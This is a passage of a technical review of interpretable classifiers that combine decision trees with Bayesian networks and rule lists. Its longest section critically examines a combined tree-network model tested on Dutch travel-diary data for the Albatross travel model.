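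The hybrid's average error was 18.4%, compared with 21.2% for the ordinary tree and 22.3% for naive Bayes. The hybrid was significantly better than the ordinary tree on 17 data sets and worse on one. The result against naive Bayes was closer, with 13 wins and 11 losses. When Seewald and colleagues let the program choose among several kinds of leaf model, its choices varied widely between test runs, probably because a typical leaf contains few cases. A small change in the data could therefore give a reader a different kind of explanation.

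Other attempts to repair naive Bayes followed NBTree. Webb, Boughton and Wang (2004) list NBTree among many such attempts and single out a variant of TAN and a method called lazy Bayesian rules for their remarkable accuracy. Lazy Bayesian rules was about as accurate as boosted decision trees.

### Networks with trees in place of tables

In a Bayesian network, the probability table for a variable doubles in size with each yes-or-no parent. Storing the table as a small tree, as Boutilier and colleagues proposed, can save many of these numbers. Friedman and Goldszmidt, in *Learning Bayesian Networks with Local Structure* (1996), give the example of an alarm that a burglary or an earthquake can set off, provided someone has armed it. With three parents, the alarm's table needs eight probabilities. A tree needs four:

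- not armed: one probability, because the alarm stays silent whatever happens
- armed, burglary: one probability, because an earthquake makes no further difference
- armed, no burglary, earthquake: one probability
- armed, no burglary, no earthquake: one probability

They also tried a simpler format, the *default table*, which lists some rows separately and gives all the others the same probability. It needs five numbers here, four for the rows in which the alarm is armed and one for the rest.

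Using fewer probabilities also affects which arrows a program finds. Friedman and Goldszmidt's program looks for the network that gives the shortest total description of the graph, the probabilities and the data. Each probability takes ½ log₂ N bits, where N is the number of cases, or about 5 bits for 1,000 cases. With a full table, the arrow from earthquake to alarm adds four probabilities, which take about 22 bits together with the 2 bits for the arrow itself. The program leaves the arrow out unless it shortens the description of the data by more than that. With a tree, the same arrow adds only one probability and about 11 bits in total, including the description of the larger tree.

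To test the method, Friedman and Goldszmidt generated between 500 and 16,000 cases from three networks built by experts, then measured how far the learned probabilities were from the true ones. Trees and default tables needed fewer cases than full tables to reach the same quality, and led to networks with more arrows but fewer probabilities. Default tables were clearly better than trees for samples of up to 8,000 cases, but trees did better on larger samples.

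To separate the benefit of better arrows in the graph from the benefit of fewer parameters, the researchers also learned a graph with one format and then estimated its probabilities with another. The table gives the error for 1,000 cases from a network that diagnoses carpal tunnel syndrome.

| Format used to find the arrows | Probabilities stored in full tables | Probabilities stored in trees |
|---|---|---|
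| Full tables | 0.954 | 0.903 |
| Trees | 0.992 | 0.855 |

The graph with more arrows helps only if the program also stores the probabilities in trees. With full tables, the extra arrows leave too few cases to estimate each probability well, which makes the network worse.

Trees inside a network can still repeat questions, as in the earlier medical example with age, smoking and a blood test. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bayesian Networks with Local Structure* (Chickering, Heckerman and Meek, 1997) uses *decision graphs*, which are trees whose branches can rejoin. In the example, a decision graph can send young patients and old non-smokers to the same question about the blood test.

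They compared the formats on 1,000 cases from ALARM, a network for monitoring patients. The score was the natural logarithm of a model's probability given the data. When the program also had to find the arrows, the best networks with trees scored about the same as those with full tables, while the best with decision graphs scored 881 points higher. However, these networks also scored higher than any the program learned with ALARM's true arrows, so a high score does not guarantee that the arrows are right.

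Neither paper tested whether these formats help a network choose the right class more often. The trees show the reader the exceptions, but the graph tends to become more crowded, and an arrow may represent an influence that matters only in one rare situation.

### A graph of predictors with a tree for each variable

The arrows in a Bayesian network can also confuse people. Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues showed Bayesian networks to users for several years before developing an alternative in *Dependency Networks for Inference, Collaborative Filtering, and Data Visualization* (2000). Their section on *Consistent Dependency Networks* describes a graph of website visitors with arrows from age and gender to income. Users correctly concluded that age and gender help predict income, but they wondered why no arrows led back, since income also helps predict age and gender. They were also surprised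 to learn that age and gender depend on each other given income.

People often understood such graphs well when the researchers could tell them that the arrows represented causes. They had trouble when the arrows represented only prediction. Training helped, but many users lost interest before they had learned enough. In 2025, Nyberg and colleagues were still working on ways to make Bayesian networks easier to understand.

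In a *dependency network*, each variable has an arrow from every variable in its Markov blanket. If income, age and gender are all in one another's Markov blankets, for example, each has an arrow to the other two. To learn such a network, the program grows a decision tree for each variable, using all the other variables as attributes. It draws an arrow from X to Y if and only if the tree for Y contains a question about X.

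On the loan data, the tree for default would split only on income, and so would the tree for education. The tree for income would split on both default and education. The graph would therefore have arrows in both directions between income and each of the other two variables, but none between default and education. It would show the link between income and education that the ordinary loan tree leaves out, and a reader could still use that tree to follow a prediction of default.

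The section on *Data Visualization* describes DNetViewer, a viewer for these networks. Double-clicking a variable opens its tree. A slider controls how many links appear, adding them from strongest to weakest as the user moves it up. The program ranks the links by the order in which a greedy search would add them if it grew all the trees at the same time. The slider helps users tell strong links from weak ones, which ordinary network diagrams draw alike.

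The researchers used the viewer on records of about 5,000 people's internet use in January 1997. The graph had many links among demographic attributes and many among types of internet use, but few between the two groups. With the slider halfway up, the strongest link between the groups connected a person's sex with visits to pornographic pages.

The arrows in a learned dependency network don't always come in pairs, because the program grows each tree separately from limited data. Heckerman and colleagues consider a one-way arrow from X to Y informative, since it means that X is a significant predictor of Y but Y is not a significant predictor of X. They caution that this holds only in the context of the other variables. For example, variable masking can leave a good predictor without an arrow.

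A shorter paper by the same group, *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization*, compared Bayesian networks with dependency networks at predicting which television programs, web pages or news stories people would choose. Bayesian networks were slightly more accurate. When all but one of a viewer's programs were known, Bayesian networks scored 45.6 out of 100, dependency networks 44.3, and recommending the most popular programs 13.6. Dependency networks made predictions up to six times as fast and took less memory to train.

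Dependency networks also can't show which variables are causes and which are effects, and their separately grown trees may imply inconsistent probabilities. The evidence that they are readable comes from the researchers' experience with users, not from a controlled test.

### Trees that imitate a Bayesian model

AraucanaXAI grows a surrogate tree around one patient, and Janssens and colleagues derived a tree from a whole Bayesian network to predict travel behavior. Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework*, propose a general method. The program first fits the most accurate Bayesian model it can, without worrying about readability. It then looks for the tree with the lowest value of

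distance from the model's predictions + α × number of leaves

where α sets how much accuracy the user will give up for a smaller tree. The distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, averaged over cases:

D = Σ p(c) × log₂ [ p(c) / q(c) ]

Here p(c) is the model's probability for class c and q(c) is the tree's. If the model gives an applicant a 67% chance of default and the tree gives 50%, the distance is about 0.08 bits. The distance is zero if p and q are equal.

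A tree grown from a model's predictions can be more accurate than one grown from the data, because recorded outcomes contain noise that a good model smooths out. In one demonstration, where the true relationship was a smooth curve, a tree grown directly from noisy measurements overfitted. A tree of the same depth trained on a smoother model's predictions came closer to the curve.

The main experiments used *Bayesian additive regression trees* (BART), an ensemble that adds up the predictions of many small trees. The task was to predict numbers rather than classes, so the experiments measured the typical size of an error instead of accuracy. At almost every tree size, trees trained to imitate BART had smaller errors than trees grown directly from the data, although the difference was not significant for the smallest trees.

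The researchers also compared their method with *born-again trees*, which imitate a random forest. The table gives average errors over 50 runs and the average sizes of the born-again trees.

| Data set | Random forest | Born-again tree | Tree imitating BART, 15 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body fat | 4.84 | 5.26 (20 leaves) | 5.16 |
| Baseball players | 755.9 | 1,020.1 (15 leaves) | 768.6 |
| Car insurance risk | 0.64 | 0.79 (20 leaves) | 0.75 |
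| Bicycle rentals | 681.8 | 907.4 (34 leaves) | 904.2 |
| Fuel economy | 2.83 | 3.39 (28 leaves) | 3.43 |
| Wine quality | 0.60 | 0.66 (43 leaves) | 0.66 |

The trees imitating BART had similar or smaller errors, often with far fewer leaves. But on most of the data sets, both kinds of tree were clearly less accurate than the forest. For bicycle rentals, the 15-leaf tree's error was a third larger. A user who needs the better predictions would have to keep the complex model and treat the tree as an approximate guide to it.

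The evidence on stability is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Afrabandpey and colleagues grew trees from ten bootstrap samples and measured how much the trees' questions and cut-offs differed, where 0 means two trees matched. For body fat, imitating BART lowered the average difference from 0.71 to 0.62, but two samples still usually produced quite different trees. The changes on the other five data sets were not significant, and on one of them the average rose slightly.

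A surrogate tree also copies its model's mistakes. In the loan example, a tree that imitates the network with an arrow from income to education needs only the question about income. A tree that imitates naive Bayes needs a second question, about education, and wrongly predicts "repay" for people with low income and high education. This error comes from double counting, but a reader would not know that from the tree's simple rule.

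### Probabilities over whole trees and rule lists

"Bayesian" can also describe how a program learns a model instead of the model itself. The program gives each possible tree a prior probability and updates it using the data:

P(tree | data) ∝ P(data | tree) × P(tree)

Chipman, George and McCulloch proposed a Bayesian method for decision trees in 1998. Under their prior, a node at depth d splits with probability α(1 + d)^−β, which makes small trees more probable. With α = 0.95 and β = 1, this probability is 95% for the top node, 48% for a node one level down and 32% for a node two levels down. Since there are too many trees to check them all, the program moves from tree to tree by small random changes and visits the more probable ones more often.

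This search easily gets stuck. In *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) tested whether a program of this type could tell if X had won finished games of tic-tac-toe. It was right 71% of the time, compared with 90% for ordinary CART. On a large medical data set, the program ran out of memory.

Bayesian Rule Lists narrows its search by first collecting conditions that apply to enough cases. It then arranges some of them into an ordered list of if-then rules. The prior favors short lists and rules with few conditions. At each step of the search, the program adds, removes or moves one rule.

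Letham and colleagues used it to predict strokes in 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The records covered 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, as well as age and gender, and 14% of the patients had a stroke within a year. They set the prior to expect about three rules with one condition each. The program produced this list from one of five training sets:

| Check in order, stop at the first match | Stroke risk | 95% interval |
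|---|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body *and* over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| Transient ischemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| Blocked or narrowed carotid artery, without tissue death | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| Altered consciousness *and* over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

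The intervals show how uncertain each risk estimate is, which an ordinary tree does not. But each line applies only to patients who match none of the lines above it. The 23.8% risk, for example, excludes mini-stroke patients who also have a cerebrovascular disorder, because the second line already covers them. A doctor who reads one line by itself can therefore misunderstand it, even though the list is short.

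The next table compares its performance with other methods, using the average AUC over five tests.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average over many rule lists | 0.775 |
| Random forest | 0.774 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 |
| Single rule list | 0.756 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 |
| CART | 0.704 |
| C5.0 (successor to C4.5) | 0.704 |

CHADS₂ is a score that doctors calculate by hand from five risk factors. The comparison favors the rule list somewhat, because the program learned from the same database that supplied the test patients, while researchers had developed CHADS₂ on different patients. But CART and C5.0 had the same advantage and still did worse than the list. All five training sets produced seven-line lists that shared many conditions, so Letham and colleagues suggest that rule lists may be more stable than trees.

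The rule list classified every tic-tac-toe game correctly. But the researchers had set the prior's expected values to eight rules and three conditions per rule, matching the eight ways to get three in a row. A user who knew less about the answer in advance might get a less accurate list.

Predictions averaged over many lists were as accurate as a random forest's on the stroke data, but a doctor can't read the average. Letham and colleagues therefore chose a single list, the most probable one among those of typical length and complexity, which lowered the AUC by 0.019. They suggest a user could also predict with the average and show a few lists as example explanations.

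Afrabandpey and colleagues object to building readability into the prior. They argue that a prior should express beliefs about how the data arose, and a doctor's wish for a short list is not evidence about strokes. They would fit the accurate model first and then choose a simple one with similar predictions. For the stroke data, this would mean searching for the short list that best matches the average, which may not be the most probable list. Letham and colleagues did not try this, so their results don't show how much of the lost accuracy it could recover.

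## A combined model tested on Dutch travel diaries

In 2006, before Afrabandpey and colleagues took the same approach, Janssens and colleagues fitted accurate Bayesian networks and then derived readable trees from them. Their reasoning was close to the common view that networks predict better and trees are easier to read. They tested the combination on Albatross, a program that predicts how people travel over the course of a day.

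### Albatross and its rules

Theo Arentze and Harry Timmermans developed Albatross for the Dutch Ministry of Transport. It predicts which activities a person will do, where, when, for how long, with whom and by what means of transport. Many other travel models assume that people choose the option that benefits them most. Albatross uses if-then rules instead. *ALBATROSS* (Arentze, Hofman and colleagues, 2000) bases the model on theories about the shortcuts consumers use in complex situations, so the rules are meant to describe how people decide as well as predict what they do.

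The program builds a day's schedule through nine kinds of decision. It first predicts how the person gets to work. It then goes through extra activities in a fixed order, from daily shopping to leisure, and decides whether to add each one, who comes along and how long it lasts. Further rules set the start time, link trips together, and choose the transport and location. Many decisions use the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the schedule.

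In the original version, each kind of decision had its own CHAID tree. Moons's *Modelling Activity-Diary Data* lists nine trees with 524 leaves in total. The smallest, for transport to work, has 23 leaves, and the largest, for adding an activity, has 106.

In 2004, Janssens and colleagues replaced the trees with Bayesian networks and found that the networks did better on all nine decisions. But Albatross uses rules, so they had to convert each network into a table with one rule for every combination of attribute values. The 2006 paper shows a small network that predicts how long an activity lasts from four attributes, including the day of the week and the number of cars in the household. The attributes have two, three, two and seven values, so the table needs 2 × 3 × 2 × 7 = 84 rules.

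Each of those rules has four conditions, even where one would be enough, and some never apply to anyone. This doesn't make the predictions less accurate, but it defeats the purpose of using rules that resemble human reasoning.

### Growing a tree from a network

The combined method, which Janssens and colleagues call a Bayesian Network Augmented Tree (BNT), first learns a network from the data and then uses the network's probabilities to grow a tree. It calculates the mutual information between each attribute and the decision, which is the same quantity as ID3's information gain, and splits on the attribute with the most. For each branch, it enters the attribute's value into the network as evidence, setting the probability of that value to 1 and updating all the other probabilities. It then recalculates the mutual information for the remaining attributes and repeats the process.

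The paper illustrates this with an invented network that predicts whether someone travels by bicycle or car. Driver's license, number of cars and gender each have an arrow to the choice of transport, and these three variables are independent of one another.

| License | Cars | Gender | Share of people | Chance of cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | one | male | 9% | 20% |
| yes | one | female | 3% | 40% |
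| yes | more | male | 36% | 60% |
| yes | more | female | 12% | 80% |
| no | one | male | 6% | 70% |
| no | one | female | 2% | 10% |
| no | more | male | 24% | 40% |
| no | more | female | 8% | 30% |

Overall, 50.6% of these people cycle. The figure is 57% among those with a license and 41% among those without. These numbers are invented, so they don't show that license holders cycle more in reality. The next table shows the mutual information in bits, with the last row calculated only for people without a license.

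| Evidence entered | License | Cars | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0178 | 0.0135 | 0.0009 |
| Has a license | – | 0.0763 | 0.0228 |
| Has no license | – | 0.0144 | 0.0233 |

The tree therefore splits people first by whether they have a license. It then splits license holders by number of cars and everyone else by gender, although gender was almost useless for the first split. It also splits men without a license by number of cars, because they are likely to cycle if they have one car and to drive if they have more. The resulting tree has five leaves, and its predictions match the network's for all eight kinds of people. The network's own table would need eight rules with three conditions each.

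### What the network changes

If the network reproduced the frequencies in the data exactly, the program would choose the same questions as ID3, so any difference comes from the way the network simplifies the data.

Some of that simplification could help, because a network estimates its probability tables from all the cases, not just the few left in a branch. If its graph is roughly right, it can still give reasonable estimates far down the tree.

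Janssens and colleagues also hoped that the trees would be more stable, because the network already accounts for the correlations that cause variable masking. In the loan example, suppose the program has learned the chain default – income – education. Education then affects the prediction only through income, so it can never carry more information about default than income does, and the tree always starts with income. But with only fifty applicants, the program might learn the chain default – education – income instead, and the tree would start with education, so instability in the learned graph would still make the tree unstable.

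Janssens and colleagues made another simplification that could do harm. Before using a network, they removed attributes that reduced the uncertainty about the decision by less than 0.05 bits. This rule would have removed all three attributes in the bicycle example, even though the number of cars reduces the uncertainty by 0.076 bits among license holders. It could therefore remove an attribute that matters only for some travelers before the tree can use it.

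In *Aiming for Parsimony in the Sequential Analysis of Activity-Diary Data*, Moons and Wets consider it most important that a travel model respond to things policy can change, such as the level of transport service. If train service drops out of the model, a ministry can't use the model to predict the effects of better service.

### Accuracy on the nine decisions

The data came from 1,649 people in two towns south of Rotterdam, Hendrik-Ido-Ambacht and Zwijndrecht. In February 1997 they kept diaries of everything they did on two consecutive days, at home and elsewhere. For each decision, Janssens and colleagues trained on a random 75% of the cases and tested on the rest. The table gives accuracy on the test cases, with the number of options for each decision in parentheses.

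| Decision | CHAID tree | Network | Combined tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport to work (4) | 66.7% | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| Whether to add an activity (2) | 71.6% | 79.2% | 79.1% |
| Company (3) | 48.4% | 53.4% | 53.5% |
| Duration (3) | 38.8% | 40.5% | 40.2% |
| Start time (6) | 35.4% | 38.0% | 39.3% |
| Linking trips (4) | 80.9% | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| Transport for other activities (4) | 49.5% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
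| Location, first step (7) | 58.9% | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Location, second step (6) | 32.6% | 42.0% | 41.9% |
| Average | 53.6% | 59.2% | 59.5% |

The combined tree beat CHAID on every decision and was about as accurate as the network it came from. It outperformed the network most clearly on start time, where the network had overfitted. The network's accuracy fell from 47.7% on the training data to 38.0% on the test data, while the combined tree's fell only from 42.3% to 39.3%.

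But the lead over CHAID may be partly an artifact of scoring. A tree can predict the most common answer in a leaf or draw an answer at random in proportion to the leaf's frequencies. Moons used the second method, because it may better reproduce how often people do each thing overall, and reported each tree's chance of being right. The CHAID figures are identical to the CHAID training scores in the 2006 paper on all nine decisions.

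Drawing at random lowers the score. In the data on whether to add an activity, 79% of the cases have the same answer. Always giving that answer is right 79% of the time, but drawing at random in proportion is right only

0.79² + 0.21² ≈ 0.67

of the time. Moons reports 0.669 for a model that does exactly this. The network and the combined tree both score about 79%, no better than always giving the common answer. CHAID's tree would also have scored at least 79% on its training cases if it had chosen the most common answer in each leaf. So the apparent lead of more than seven points on this decision probably says little about the models.

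Janssens and colleagues don't state how they turned the networks' probabilities into answers, so the size of the effect on the other decisions is unknown. If the 2004 study scored its trees the same way, its result has the same weakness. The comparison between the network and the combined tree is more reliable, since their scores on this decision suggest that both chose the most common answer.

A different kind of classifier also came close to the networks. In *Using an Adapted Classification Based on Associations Algorithm*, Janssens, Wets and colleagues collected if-then rules that held often enough in the diaries, sorted them by how often they were right, and classified each case by the first rule that matched. The method averaged 58.5% on the test cases, against the same 53.6% for CHAID. It used no network, so either several methods are better than CHAID at these decisions or CHAID's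 score is too low.

Moons's own comparison used the same measure for every method, and naive Bayes did worse than CHAID on all nine decisions. These naive Bayes models used only two or three attributes each, so their results are weak evidence of how well a full network could perform.

### Whole days

Janssens and colleagues then ran all nine decisions in sequence to predict full schedules for the 1,649 people. They compared these with the diaries using *sequence alignment*, which biologists developed to compare strands of DNA. It finds the least effort needed to turn one sequence into another by inserting, deleting and substituting items, so a score of zero means that the schedules match. In the overall score, a single operation can correct several features of an activity at once, so this score is lower than the sum of the scores for individual features.

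| Distance from the diaries | CHAID trees | Networks | Combined trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of activity | 2.86 | 0.06 | 2.15 |
| Company | 3.23 | 0.06 | 2.60 |
| Location | 3.18 | 2.12 | 2.14 |
| Transport | 4.60 | 0.06 | 3.78 |
| Overall | 8.46 | 1.58 | 6.25 |

Janssens and colleagues interpret these results as a trade-off in which the combined trees perform somewhat worse than the networks but produce rules that people can understand. But the networks' scores are hard to believe. A distance of 0.06 for company means that almost every schedule had the right people in it, yet the networks predicted company correctly in only 53% of the test cases. They were also no better than the combined trees at predicting company or at choosing transport for non-work activities.

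Moons's results for the same diaries make the scores look even stranger. Across six methods, the overall distance ranged only from 8.3 to 9.0, on both training and test data. Guessing from overall frequencies, without using any attributes, gave a distance of about 9. A good tree improved on guessing by roughly half a point, while the networks supposedly improved on it by more than seven.

Janssens and colleagues do not explain this. The networks may have built the schedules using some of the diarists' actual answers as evidence, which would also fit the much worse score for location. The result could equally be a calculation error. Until someone reproduces it, it is poor evidence that the networks are better, or of how much performance is lost by using a readable tree.

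The combined trees' 6.25 is more plausible but also well outside Moons's range. Janssens and colleagues suspect that the combined trees predicted fewer activities, which could explain part of the improvement. An omitted activity takes one insertion to correct, whereas a wrong one can take both a deletion and an insertion. A model can therefore get a better score by leaving out uncertain activities.

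### Trips between places

For planning roads and trains, the number of trips between places matters more than what any one person does in a day. The third test divided the area into 20 zones and counted the predicted and observed trips for each of the 400 pairs of origin and destination. The table shows the correlation between the two sets of counts, first for all trips and then for trips broken down further. The last column gives Moons's training results for guessing from overall frequencies. These come from a separate run, but Moons's CHAID results are within about 0.01 of those in the 2006 paper.

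| Trips counted by | CHAID trees | Networks | Combined trees | Guessing (Moons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and destination only | 0.954 | 0.964 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| Also means of transport | 0.877 | 0.955 | 0.850 | 0.841 |
| Also day | 0.960 | 0.971 | 0.950 | 0.943 |
| Also main activity | 0.890 | 0.935 | 0.828 | 0.806 |

The combined trees did worse than CHAID in three of the four comparisons and tied in the other. When the counts distinguished means of transport or main activity, the combined trees' performance was closer to that of guessing than to that of CHAID.

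Janssens and colleagues suggest that the combined trees predicted too few activities, perhaps because they had fewer rules. This can't fully explain a lower correlation, because a model that predicted exactly half of every observed count would still have a correlation of 1. The missing trips must also have been unevenly spread. The trees may, for example, have left out mostly the less common activities. Janssens and colleagues also write that the combined trees and CHAID's had more or less the same number of rules, but they don't give the counts.

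Moons and Wets give a reason to doubt that fewer rules were the cause. They removed weak attributes before growing C4.5 trees for the same nine decisions, which cut the total number of leaves from 532 to 199. The smaller trees predicted 4.9 activities per day on the test data, slightly below the 5.2 that people had reported. But the correlation hardly changed, going from 0.942 to 0.947 for all trips and from 0.856 to 0.849 when trips were separated by means of transport. Planners could therefore get much shorter rule sets without first learning a network.

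The 2006 paper recommends networks when accuracy matters most. When people need to understand the rules, it favors the combined trees for predicting schedules and suggests that CHAID may be better for more detailed work.

### Stability, readers and later studies

Janssens and colleagues report "initial indications" that the combined trees are more stable than ordinary ones, but they used only one split of one data set. To establish this, they would have needed to grow both kinds of tree from several samples and compare the structures, as Afrabandpey and colleagues later did for their own method.

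The study also didn't test whether people could understand the rules. It argues that the combined trees are easier to read than the networks because they have fewer rules and a rule need not include every condition. That is a reasonable argument for preferring them to an 84-row table, but it doesn't show that a planner would understand them any better than CHAID's trees, which were about the same size.

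The 2006 paper recommended repeating the comparison on other data, but no independent team seems to have done so. *Towards a Novel Classifier for the Representation of Bounded Rationality* (Janssens and Wets, 2015) returned to the search for a better classifier, as a chapter in a book on how people make travel choices with limited time and knowledge. Janssens and Wets had both worked on the 2006 paper, so the chapter isn't independent support.

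Other work on Albatross continued to use ordinary trees. Sammour, Bellemans and colleagues (2012), whose group included Janssens and Wets, still described it as a model that predicts schedules with CHAID. *Analyzing the Predictive Performance of Scheduler Process Models of Rule-based Activity-based Models* (Sammour, 2013) adapted Albatross to travel diaries from Flanders and compared CHAID, C4.5, logistic regression and a method that predicts all the decisions together, but not the combined tree. *A validation measure for computational scheduler activity-based transportation models* (Sammour and Vanhoof, 2018) concluded that a decision tree model performed better than "diverse data mining approaches". Vanhoof had also co-written the 2006 paper.
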